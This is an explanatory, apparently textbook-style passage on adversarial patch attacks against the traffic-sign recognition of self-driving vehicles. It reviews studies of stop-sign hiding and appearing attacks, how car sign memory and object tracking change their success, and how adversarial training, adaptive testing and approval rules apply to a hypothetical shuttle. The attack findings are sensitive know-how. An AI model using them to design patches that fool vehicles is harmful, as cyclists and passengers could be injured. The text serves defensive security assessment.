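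Morgulis and colleagues first tested which signs were worth printing. They displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from several angles at distances of 7 to 15 metres, and ran the photographs through a different model from the one they had used to design the signs. About 100 signs scored above 0.9, and the researchers chose by hand which of them to print. They then drove the car around a test track at 30 to 70 km/h, past a mix of clean and altered signs.

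About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. This figure would be far too high for an altered sign chosen at random, since the researchers had already discarded more than nine in ten. It is more relevant to an attacker with time to prepare, who would also put up only the best signs.

Simulation is much cheaper than testing on a track. Shen and colleagues cite a cost of $250,000 for one self-driving test vehicle, and consider simulation better in every respect they compared except realism. They checked realism by comparing 20 real drives towards an altered stop sign with drives on a similar simulated road. The correlation between the real and simulated detection results averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, which they judged sufficient for their purpose.

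A correlation of 0.75 means that detection tended to succeed and fail at similar points in both settings, but the attack may not have worked equally often in each. The correlation could be just as high if a simulator made every patch 20 percentage points less effective at every distance. The shuttle team should therefore use simulation to search for the most dangerous combinations of speed, light and weather, and then measure the success rate for those combinations on a track.

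### The 2022 survey and PASS

Researchers were slow to test whole systems. Of the 54 attacks and nine defences in Shen and colleagues' 2022 survey, only 16 (25.4%) included a test of how the vehicle drove. The share was 7.4% for object detection by camera, the most popular subject. By comparison, every attack on drones in an earlier survey had a system-level test, as did 94% of attacks on speech and speaker recognition.

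The survey introduces a test platform called PASS to help close this gap, and uses it to test three published attacks that hide stop signs. The simulated vehicle approached a junction on a straight city road at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h), in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, making 45 combinations. The tests also varied how the software estimated the distance to the sign and whether it used a map that included the sign.

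Attacks that fooled the model often did not change what the vehicle did. The ShapeShifter attack hid the stop sign in more than 90% of images within 10 metres, but the vehicle ran the sign only at 10 mph. With each of the other two attacks, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) and Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB), the model missed the sign in 50 consecutive images at 10 mph, but the vehicle did not run the sign in any combination tested.

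The main reason was object tracking, in which software links detections of the same object across successive images. The simulated vehicle processed 20 images a second. Its tracker accepted a sign after four detections and discarded it only after 40 consecutive misses, or two seconds. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of images and each image is independent, the chance that it hides the sign in any given 40 consecutive images is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. The attacks worked best at close range, after the tracker had already accepted the sign.

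This also helps explain why ShapeShifter worked only at low speed. Without braking, a vehicle takes 2.2 seconds to cover the last 10 metres at 10 mph, which is long enough for the tracker to discard the sign, but only 1.5 seconds at 15 mph.

The PASS results are weaker evidence of vehicle safety than they may seem. The simulated road had only one layout, and the researchers could not reproduce SIB, so they simulated it by making the model miss signs at the rates in the original paper. More importantly, none of the three attacks was designed to defeat the tracker. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail could still have no effect on the whole system. But according to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, when attacks in the same study accounted for the vehicle's physical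 properties, such as its braking and sensor positions, their success rate rose by about 70%. An attack may therefore fail against the vehicle because its designer was trying to fool only the model.

No newer figure seems directly comparable with the 25.4%. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2017 and January 2024 and got 9,748 results. Only 21 papers met all their criteria, which included reporting what the vehicle did after the model's error. Eighteen were about cars and three about drones, and most used simulators. These counts don't give the share of all attack research that meets the criteria, because many of the search results were irrelevant and the reviewers excluded many journals and conferences. Still, the small number suggests that published tests of the whole vehicle remained uncommon.

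### Thirty attempts to hide signs from commercial cars

The best evidence about products on sale comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The researchers tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, labelled C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 could recognise stop signs, C3 and C4 speed-limit signs, and C2 both.

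The researchers chose RP2, SIB and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes"), the three published hiding attacks that had worked on unfamiliar models in physical tests. To make black-box transfer attacks, they prepared each one on two substitute models. YOLOv5 finds and classifies objects in a single step, while Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that may contain an object. The three attacks, two substitute models and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations.

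On the roof of a car park, they drove each car towards the sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to react to it, which was before passing a stop sign and at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. They ran each combination three times. They also tested clean signs, which the cars displayed in all 15 runs.

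| Car and sign | Combinations that worked in all three runs | Combinations that failed in all three runs | Car remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 | 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 0 | 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations always succeeded and 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the average rate against unfamiliar models was 51.6%. The difference probably isn't because the researchers reproduced the attacks badly. When they tested their copies on the models from the original papers, RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%).

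The original rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate against unfamiliar models, 89.8%, but failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but it hid the stop sign from C2 in every run when the researchers prepared it on Faster R-CNN. It failed when they prepared it on YOLOv5. SIB worked on C2 when prepared on YOLOv5 but not on Faster R-CNN. A tester who tried only RP2 prepared on YOLOv5 would have reported that C2 was safe.

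Three runs are too few to measure an attack's success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as 37% after three successes, or as high as 63% after three failures. Wang and colleagues explain that testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during 30 runs per sign.

The researchers tested only on sunny afternoons, so the results don't cover rain, dusk or headlights. A person drove while the researchers watched the display, and no car had to brake for a sign, so the study tested the whole sign-recognition system but not the car's driving. The signs were not on any map, so the test was more like the shuttle's roadworks than an ordinary junction.

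Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This claim is too strong, because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested one model from each of four brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one to three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20 to 60 seconds they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4, but not C1, still behaved as if the sign were there in every run. They call this spatial memorisation, because the car keeps the sign in memory until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes. A typical tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

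Memory makes a hiding attack harder, because it has to work every time the car could detect the sign, and an appearing attack easier, because one false detection is enough. Suppose a car has ten independent opportunities to detect a sign. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall with a probability of 0.9^10, or 35%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each one succeeds overall with a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, even though it would look weaker than the hiding attack in a test of the model alone.

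Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They divide the distance *d* over which the car can detect the sign into *n* equal bands and measure the attack's success rate in each. If the car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign, it has *m* = *d*/(*vt*) opportunities. Then

SysHA = (*h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*)

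SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ)]^(*m*/*n*)

where *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the hiding attack's success rates in the bands and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the appearing attack's. The exponent *m*/*n* is the number of opportunities in each band. If the two attacks have equal rates in every band and the car has at least one opportunity, SysAA is never lower than SysHA. With five opportunities and a rate of 50% at each, SysHA is 3.1% and SysAA is 96.9%, a gap of 93.8 percentage points.

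The researchers then applied SysHA to white-box versions of the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memorisation times of up to one second.

| Attack | Average success across distances | Success in the weakest 5-metre band | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
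| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

FTE worked 88.9% of the time within 5 metres but only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car would almost certainly detect the sign and remember it. When transferred to six other models, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% by the ordinary measure and 12.6% by SysHA. The SysHA figure is closer to the 6.67% measured on the commercial cars.

Memory can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Averaged across distances, the white-box version of SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeded more often, at 87.6% compared with 45.1%. Similarly, one design for extending the range of false signs improved the average success rate by 22% but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, so a simpler false sign would have been almost as effective.

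Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the commercial cars. C1 had no sign memory and resisted all six attacks, while C2 had it and failed twice. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software, so they don't know why C2's stop-sign recognition was so vulnerable.

The formulas also assume that the opportunities are independent, which is doubtful because the patch, light and model are the same throughout the approach. If an attack either worked at every opportunity or failed at every one, the hiding attack in the example would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%, and the appearing attack 10% instead of 65%. The real success rates are probably between these extremes, so a team should use the measures to decide what to test on the track, not to replace those tests.

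Another reason SysHA can understate the danger to the cyclist is that it counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. Suppose the shuttle can first detect a clean sign at 56 metres and needs half a second to memorise it. At 40 km/h it has ten opportunities, but the last three end within 12 metres of the line, too late to stop even with hard braking. The patch therefore has to work only seven times in a row, which has a 48% chance (0.9^7), rather than ten times, which has a 35% chance (0.9^10).

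Speed also affects whether an attack succeeds. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so if it needs one second to memorise a sign, it has about 22 opportunities to do so. At 40 km/h it has four or five. A hiding attack must work at every opportunity, so one that works 90% of the time at each would succeed overall about 10% of the time at the lower speed and about 60% at the higher one. The slow driving in the car-park tests may have made C2, C3 and C4 look safer than they would be on a road. In PASS, however, driving slowly helped the attacker, because the tracker discarded the sign after two seconds without a detection. The shuttle team can't tell which speed is more dangerous until it knows how the shuttle discards signs.

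### How test results change the ranking

A component test can overstate the danger of an attack, as it did for RP2 and SIB in PASS, or understate it. An appearing attack that fools the model in one image out of ten might look harmless, but it could make a vehicle with sign memory brake on most approaches. A low success rate in model tests is therefore a risky reason to discard an attack, especially if it is an appearing attack rather than a hiding one.

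The average success rate can also be low when one product is fully vulnerable. The overall rate in the study was 6.67%, but two of the six attacks on C2's stop-sign recognition worked every time, and C2 was one of only two cars tested that could recognise stop signs. An attacker who finds one patch that works can use it against every car of that model. The shuttles all run the same software, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the whole fleet. The team should therefore report the worst result for each software version alongside the average.

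The next table shows how some invented results would change the shuttle team's ranking.

| Threat | Invented result | Change to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from public models on the temporary sign | The model misses the sign in 70% of images, but the shuttle stops in all 299 simulated approaches and all 29 on the track | Lower the priority for this attacker, and keep the threat on the list |
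| Patch designed on the maker's model | The shuttle enters the junction in 12 of 30 approaches on the track | Fix this first, and protect the model more carefully |
| Poster of a stop sign beside the road | The model reports the sign in 10% of images, and the shuttle brakes hard in 18 of 30 approaches | Raise the priority |
| Either patch, with the sign on the map | The shuttle stops every time | Raise the priority of attacks on the map, since safety now depends on it |

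In the first row, a month's work was not enough, so the team should raise the estimated effort but keep the threat. The attacker might still succeed by using a different substitute model, a choice that determined the result for C2, or by learning how the shuttle keeps signs in memory and designing a patch to suit.

The team should also record how directly each threat has been demonstrated. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels for research on AI security, from theory independent of any vehicle to a vulnerability someone has exploited in practice. A patch that works on the track is much closer to the top level than one that works only on image files, even if both have the same risk value.

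Each entry needs to include the software version and the test conditions, because a small change to the software can reverse the result. Suppose the engineers respond to the poster by making the planner wait for two detections instead of one. With the ten independent opportunities from the earlier example, the appearing attack's success rate falls from 65% to 26%, but the hiding attack's rises from 35% to 74%. The shuttle would brake for fewer false signs but miss more real ones, so the team would have to retest both attacks before releasing the change.

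## Using the findings in adversarial training

In one of the invented test results, a patch designed on the maker's own model sent the shuttle into the junction in 12 of 30 approaches. The engineers could respond with adversarial training, which means retraining the sign-reading model on attacked images until it reads them correctly. Whether this helps depends largely on how closely the attacks used in training match those in the threat model.

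### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training adjusts a model so that it makes as few errors as possible on its training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal, which is to make few errors on the most damaging version of each image that an attacker could produce. The developer looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

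where

- x is a training image and y is its correct label, such as "stop"
- θ is the model's parameters, and f_θ is the model with those parameters
- δ is a change to the image
- Δ is the perturbation set, which contains every change the attacker is assumed able to make
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves further from the correct label
- E is the average over the training images.

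The maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the most harmful change to each image. The minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the parameters so that even this change does little harm. One training step on a picture of a stop sign works like this:

1. The training program starts with no change to the image and calculates the loss.
2. For each pixel, it works out whether a higher or lower value would increase the loss.
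3. It moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction. If the total change is now outside Δ, the program brings it back to the nearest change that Δ allows.
4. It repeats the second and third steps several times without changing the model.
5. It then keeps the altered image fixed and adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the model's output moves closer to "stop".

Suppose Δ lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the program moves in steps of 3. A value of 100 rises to 103, then 106, then 109, which the program cuts back to 108.

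If the loss is small for every change in Δ, no change in Δ can fool the model. But the program that searches for the worst change may not find it. Mądry and colleagues repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and got very similar losses. They concluded that other attacks based on gradients were unlikely to do much better, which is reasonable but unproven.

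On small photographs in ten categories, their best model was right 46% of the time under the strongest attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

### The threat model as a perturbation set

The adversarial training objective already assumes a white-box attacker, because the search uses the model's own gradients. Δ, the set of allowed perturbations, has to specify what the attacker can reach and alter.

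Much of the research on adversarial training lets the attacker change every pixel by a small amount, such as 8/255, or 0.031 of the full range. Someone with a sticker can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 1 and about 32 times the limit, but only on the sign. For each pixel *i*, the two sets are

- small changes everywhere: |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel
- a patch: |δᵢ| ≤ 1 inside the patch, and δᵢ = 0 outside it.

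A model could be perfectly robust to the first set and still fail on the second. At 31 metres, a patch 30 cm wide covers only about 10 by 10 pixels of the shuttle's camera image, but it can change those 100 pixels completely.

Training on the wrong set can help or do harm. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested object detectors on photographs of people with adversarial patches, using the same kind of score out of 100 as the runway tests. Training on small changes to every pixel raised the score of one detector, Faster R-CNN, from 37.3 to 56.1, but lowered that of another, FCOS, from 53.9 to 29.9. A team that saw only the first result might expect the same training to protect any model.

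Adversarial training only on patches can also leave a detector vulnerable to other attacks. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN only on square patches, it scored 1.6 and 0.8 against two kinds of clothing with adversarial patterns, which cover much more of a person than a patch does.

The team can't avoid the problem by making Δ as large as possible. In another experiment, doubling the width of the training patches reduced the score against patches from 78.3 to 63.4, and against one kind of clothing from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches hide too much of the object for the model to learn from what remains. For example, a camera model can't learn to read a stop sign if the attacker in training can cover the whole sign.

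### From image classifiers to object detectors

An early defence against physical attacks, published in 2020, was designed for models that classify whole images. The attacker in its threat model could put one small rectangle anywhere in the picture and fill it with any pattern. Training on images containing such rectangles made the classifiers highly robust to the physical attacks the researchers tested.

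The method is too slow for detectors, which have to find many objects in each image. Li and colleagues calculate that each training step needs *n*(*t* + *k*) passes through the model, where *n* is the number of objects, *t* the number of steps spent choosing a place for the patch and *k* the number spent designing it. With 10 objects, 20 steps to place the patch and 10 to design it, each training step needs 300 passes.

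PBCAT, the method that Li and colleagues propose, gives each object a 50% chance of carrying a patch and puts the patch in a random place on the object. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes affect the loss most. It also adds faint noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image. The table shows how Faster R-CNN scored after each kind of training.

| Training | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, patch | Synthetic images, no attack | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
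|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Small changes to every pixel | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The attacker knew the trained model in all of those tests. PBCAT also raised the scores against two transfer attacks prepared on the standard model, from 31.7 to 90.9 and from 54.4 to 86.3. These attacks are closer to the threat to the shuttle, which is a patch made from public models.

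The gains on clothing are impressive because the training images contained no such clothing. But Li and colleagues compared different settings for PBCAT on the same three attacks they used for the main results, so the scores may somewhat overstate its performance. They also tested the detection of people, and a patch may affect a small, flat sign differently.

### Training images that match the deployment

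A patch in a training image should look as it would on the route, so the team needs to take its placement, size, angle and lighting from the threat model and the operational design domain.

| Property | Range for the shuttle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Anywhere on the face of the sign | A larger sticker would be conspicuous |
| Width | Up to 30 cm, or about 5 pixels at 56 metres and 30 pixels at 10 metres | The patch shrinks with the sign |
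| Distance | 10 to 56 metres, mostly beyond 31 metres | The shuttle has to start braking at 31 metres |
| Angle | Up to 30 degrees from straight ahead | The sign stands about 3 metres to one side |
| Light and weather | Daylight, low sun, headlights, rain | The shuttle runs from 6 am to 10 pm, including in rain |

An attacker has to print one pattern that works as the vehicle approaches. If the training program designs a new patch for every image, it simulates a stronger attacker than this. That may be acceptable as a worst case, but it can waste effort on patches that would work from only one position. The program could instead use expectation over transformation to find one pattern that works across many views.

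The team also has to prevent the model from relying on the patches themselves to detect stop signs. Li and colleagues place their patches at random because a model could otherwise use a patch in a fixed position to locate the object. Similarly, if only stop signs carried patches in the training images, the shuttle's model might learn to associate patches with stop signs, and then report a stop sign in response to a sticker on a lamp post. The training images should therefore include patches on other signs and on lamp posts, and plenty of stop signs without patches.

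*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 30 printed patches, photographed with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. Most of the defences tested try to find and remove a patch before the detector processes the image. These defences scored 30% to 50% lower within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles. A sign 3 metres to the side stays within that range until the shuttle is about 5 metres away, so these defences would be at their weakest for almost the whole approach.

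Li and colleagues argue that digital tests of a defence are sufficient because physical attacks usually succeed less often than digital ones. Their physical evidence consists of four videos, in which PBCAT detected people in most frames. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that PAD, a defence that did very well on digital images, fell behind several defences it had beaten digitally when tested on printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. Defences as well as attacks may weaken in the real world, so the shuttle team should repeat its track tests after retraining.

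### Several threats at once

The team's list contains more than one attack on the sign-reading model, including patches and reflected sunlight. It can give each threat its own perturbation set, Δ₁ and Δ₂, and combine them in either of two ways:

- worst case: minimise E[ the larger of max over Δ₁ of L and max over Δ₂ of L ]
- weighted: minimise E[ w₁ × max over Δ₁ of L + w₂ × max over Δ₂ of L ]

The choice between average and worst-case error can change which model looks better. Suppose model A misses 2% of signs with a patch and 20% of signs in reflected sunlight, while model B misses 12% and 14%. With equal weights, A has the lower average error (11% compared with 13%), but B has the lower worst-case error (14% compared with 20%).

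An attacker who can use either method will choose sunlight against A, so worst-case training suits threats that are about equally easy to carry out. Weights are useful when the threats differ in harm or feasibility. If sunlight could only make the shuttle stop unnecessarily, the team could reasonably give it less weight than a patch that hides a stop sign. The team shouldn't base the weights on how often each attack has happened, because attackers can switch to whichever method the new model handles worst.

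PBCAT adds both patches and faint noise to the same training image. Trained on patches alone, Faster R-CNN scored 35.4 against patches, slightly less than after standard training. Adding the noise raised the score to 72.8, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6. This suggests that training on one threat can help against another, though the result comes from a single type of detector.

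### Attacks kept for the final test

If the engineers train the model on every attack they know, they have none left to test how it handles a new one. They should keep whole families of attacks out of training, since two patches made by the same design program may differ very little.

Zheng and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They retrained three defences on a large collection of patches and tested each on five types of patch from the collection and two types they had left out. None of the patches was designed to defeat the defences. The table gives the average scores.

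| Defence | Types in training, before | Types in training, after | Types left out, before | Types left out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 | 73.9 | 19.2 | 67.9 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 | 74.2 | 13.2 | 29.9 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 72.0 |

All three improved on the unfamiliar patches, which is good evidence that variety in the training data helps. After retraining, SAC and Ad-YOLO scored almost the same on the familiar patch types, but SAC scored more than twice as high as Ad-YOLO on the unfamiliar ones. A team without a held-out test could easily have chosen Ad-YOLO.

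For the shuttle, one group of engineers could use patches in training while another holds back reflected sunlight and patches designed by a different method for the final test. Once the first group has changed the model in response to the test results, those attacks are no longer unfamiliar, and the next test needs new ones.

### Adaptive attacks

After retraining, the old patch may stop working only because it was designed for the old model. An attacker who obtains the new model can design another. The team therefore needs an adaptive attack, in which the tester knows the defence and tries to defeat it. If the old patch now fails in all 30 approaches but a new one succeeds in nine, the white-box attacker's success rate is nine in 30.

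NAPGuard improved detection much less against an adaptive attack. In Zheng and colleagues' main tests, which used patches that were not designed to defeat NAPGuard, it raised Faster R-CNN's average score from 46.4 to 85.8. When Li and colleagues designed a patch to defeat both the detector and NAPGuard, the score rose only from 37.3 to 47.0. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different sets of patches. Li and colleagues tested ten defences that did not use adversarial training, and none scored above 6.0 against either kind of adversarial clothing.

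In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found that only three of eight papers on defences for driverless vehicles had tested them against any form of adaptive attack. One of the three used existing attacks, which is a weaker test than designing a new one.

*AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for driving detectors, describes both kinds of attacker. The weaker one designs a pattern for the undefended model. The stronger one knows the whole defence except for the random noise it adds while the vehicle is driving. It is fair to assume the attacker can't know this noise if the software generates it afresh each time. The attacker could still look for a pattern that works on average over many samples of noise, so the test should include that attack.

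A defence can survive an adaptive attack because the attack was weak. Zheng and colleagues found PAD relatively robust and explain that its complexity makes useful gradients hard to calculate. They give a similar explanation for DIFFender, a defence that relies on randomness. Earlier defences gave a false sense of security under these same conditions, so a tester should also try attacks that don't need gradients before trusting either defence.

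Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack in a stated perturbation set can succeed. The set is usually defined by the number and size of the patches. In one test with a single patch, two certified defences raised the YOLOv3 detector's score from 32.2 to 68.5 and 69.2, while the best defence without a proof reached 87.4. The shuttle team might accept the lower score to have the proof, but the proof would not apply to patches larger than the set allows.

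### What retraining costs

Adversarial training can make a model worse on ordinary images. Training with PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's score on ordinary photographs from 96.2 to 95.4, though it raised the score on the synthetic images by 6.1 points.

Even a small loss of accuracy on unaltered signs matters because the shuttles pass them all day. Suppose retraining raises the share of unaltered stop signs that the model misses from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the route has 20 stop signs and shuttles pass each one 96 times a day, that adds almost four missed signs daily. The map would cover most of them, but not a temporary sign. Before releasing the new model, the team should compare the expected harm from these extra accidental errors with the expected harm from the attack that retraining protects against, which might never happen.

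Training also takes longer. If the program takes ten steps to find each attack, an ordinary implementation needs about 11 passes through the model, compared with one in standard training. PBCAT avoids most of the extra passes by using the same pass to update both the attack and the model. On eight graphics processors, PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN, compared with 34 hours for training on small changes to every pixel.

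Those times leave out the training of the network that Li and colleagues started from, which someone else had already trained on attacked images. They consider such a starting point necessary for success with detectors, but they knew of none for the popular YOLO family. If the shuttle's sign reader belongs to that family, its maker might have to train the starting network itself. Mądry and colleagues found that a robust network must be considerably larger than one that only has to handle ordinary images, which could be a problem for the shuttle's onboard computer.

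### Findings that need another remedy

Some findings on the shuttle team's list have nothing to do with how the model reads a sign, and others would persist after retraining.

| Finding | Why retraining is not enough | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone covers the temporary sign | The image contains no sign to read | Get the sign onto the map sooner |
| A supplied model contains a backdoor | The trigger may be outside Δ | Check the origin of models and data, and have people check labels |
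| Tape shifts the camera's view | Objects appear in the wrong place even if the model detects them | Compare the camera with lidar, and inspect the lens |
| False satellite signals move the shuttle on the map | The sign-reading model doesn't use them | Compare the position with lidar and wheel rotation |
| A new patch still works after retraining | The model may never be robust enough | Reduce speed or suspend the service near roadworks |

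Lopez Pellicer and colleagues suggest judging defences for autonomous systems by whether they run in real time, adapt to new threats, can be interpreted and use resources efficiently. Many input checks are too slow to run in real time. The shuttle's camera delivers an image every 100 milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues timed nine defences, and only SAC (44 milliseconds), Ad-YOLO (62 milliseconds) and NutNet (71 milliseconds) processed an image in less time than that. PAD took about 32 seconds, during which the shuttle would travel more than 350 metres. A vehicle's computer might be faster or slower than the researchers' equipment, but no plausible difference would make PAD fast enough.

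Six of the nine defences in Shen and colleagues' survey were consistency checks, which compare a model's output with another source of information or with a physical rule. One looks for the gap that a real object leaves behind it in lidar data, which may be missing if false pulses created the object. Another compares the objects that lidar detects with the paths that a prediction model expects. An object that appears only for a moment would fail this check.

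The survey gives some evidence that comparing sensors works. It describes a 2021 defence that compared lidar detections with a stereo camera's and still detected attacks when the researchers attacked both sensors at once. However, the defence couldn't process data as fast as the sensors delivered it, and the shuttle would need a second camera to use it.

Comparing sensors doesn't always work, because an attack can make them give the same wrong result, as the frustum attack does with camera and lidar. Gupta and Passerone also describe a patch that hid pedestrians from both visible-light and infrared detectors in physical tests, so adding an infrared camera might not protect a cyclist. The team has to test a consistency check against an attacker who knows which sensors it compares.

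It also has to decide what the shuttle does when the sensors disagree. At ten images a second, each shuttle processes 576,000 images in a 16-hour day. A check that raised a false alarm for one image in 10,000 would therefore raise about 58 a day. Stopping each time would make the service unusable and give pranksters another way to block it. Waiting for three consecutive alarms would prevent many false stops, but the shuttle would travel 2.2 metres between the first alarm and the third.

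Lidar is little help with the patched stop sign, because it measures the sign's shape and position but usually can't read it. The shuttle could check the sign against its map, but the map is out of date during the roadworks. For those two days, the team could narrow the operational design domain by limiting the shuttle to 20 km/h near the works. Under gentle braking, it would then need about 8 metres to stop instead of 31, which would give the separate model that detects road users much more time to find the cyclist.

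Removing the two-day gap would be a better remedy. The city could tell the control room before workers put up a temporary sign. The operator could confirm the message by phone and add a stop at that point the same day. The shuttle would then stop there even if the patch still fooled its camera.

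## Using the findings in security assessment and approval

The remedy for the patch now depends on the map, the control room and the city's road crews. Before the shuttle can carry passengers, its maker has to convince an approval authority that the remedy works. This public body decides whether a type of vehicle may go on sale. Because its staff did not watch the tests, they need a written record that links the threat to a requirement, a control, a test result, the remaining risk and the person responsible for that risk.

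### The sign patch as a chain of evidence

If a requirement is vague, the rest of the record is useless. For attacks like the sticker, Pavlitska and colleagues set the goal of avoiding perception errors caused by adversarial inputs. No test could show that a model had met this goal, because it sets no limit on the attack or the failure rate. The shuttle team's requirement needs both limits. The table shows the team's record for the patch designed on the maker's own model, using invented results.

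| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone who has studied a scrapped shuttle fixes a patch to a temporary stop sign, and a shuttle hits a cyclist |
| Requirement | With a patch up to 30 cm wide on the sign, the shuttle stops before the line in at least 99% of approaches |
| First control | Retrain the sign-reading model |
| Result | A new patch still sends the shuttle into the junction in 9 of 30 approaches |
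| Second control | The operator adds the stop to the map before the crew puts up the sign |
| Result | With the stop on the map, the shuttle stops in all 299 simulated approaches and all 29 on the track |
| Remaining risk | A crew puts up a sign without telling the control room |
| Owner | The maker's head of safety, with a named contact at the city |

An assurance case turns such a record into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. A short one for the patch could look like this:

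- Claim: the shuttle stops at a temporary stop sign even if someone has fixed a patch to it.
  - Reason: the planner stops the shuttle if either the camera or the map indicates a stop, so fooling the camera is not enough.
    - Evidence: the 299 simulated approaches and the 29 on the track.
  - Reason: an outsider cannot remove the stop from the map.
    - Evidence: the shuttle rejected every altered map update that the testers sent.
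  - Assumption: the stop is on the map before the crew puts up the sign.
    - Evidence: this was true of 38 of the last 40 temporary signs.
- Limits: this route, speeds up to 40 km/h, the current software version and patches up to 30 cm wide.

The assumption about the map is the most likely to fail, because it depends on people who don't work for the maker and no test of the vehicle can check it. If 5% of temporary signs are missing from the map and the patch works 30% of the time, the shuttle would run 1.5% of temporary signs patched at random, which breaks the requirement. An attacker can raise that rate by waiting for an emergency, such as a burst water main, when a crew is most likely to forget the call. If the crew does forget, the shuttle would run that sign about 30% of the time.

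The city could make the call harder to forget by releasing temporary stop signs only to crews that quote a confirmation number from the control room. A utility company that brings its own signs would still bypass this check. The maker should record that as the new remaining risk.

The owner of a risk needs enough authority to reduce it. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the UN's vehicle security rules. They must pass security requirements on to any supplier whose parts could create a risk. If another company supplies the shuttle's sign-reading model, the contract should therefore require it to share test results and report each time it retrains the model.

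### What the road-vehicle rules require

Those UN rules are in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation dates from 2021, and this version took effect in January 2025. It is binding in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. According to *UN R155 compliance* by VicOne, a company that sells vehicle security products, the regulation covered all new vehicles in the EU from July 2024 and covers new vehicle types in Great Britain from June 2026.

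To get approval, the maker first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes it uses to find and handle risks. The certificate lasts at most three years. The maker must then assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them and test the protections. The assessment has to include interactions with external systems, so the shuttle's maker can't leave out the city's messages about roadworks.

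The regulation does not mention AI or machine learning, and it is unclear whether a patch on a road sign counts as a cyber threat. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and the patch does not touch any component. The annex of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example of manipulation is a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The matching protections are controls on remote access and measures against unauthorised access, neither of which would stop someone from putting a patch on a sign. A manufacturer would still find it hard to justify ignoring the patch, because the regulation also requires it to consider "any other relevant risk" and to find another protection when the listed ones are insufficient.

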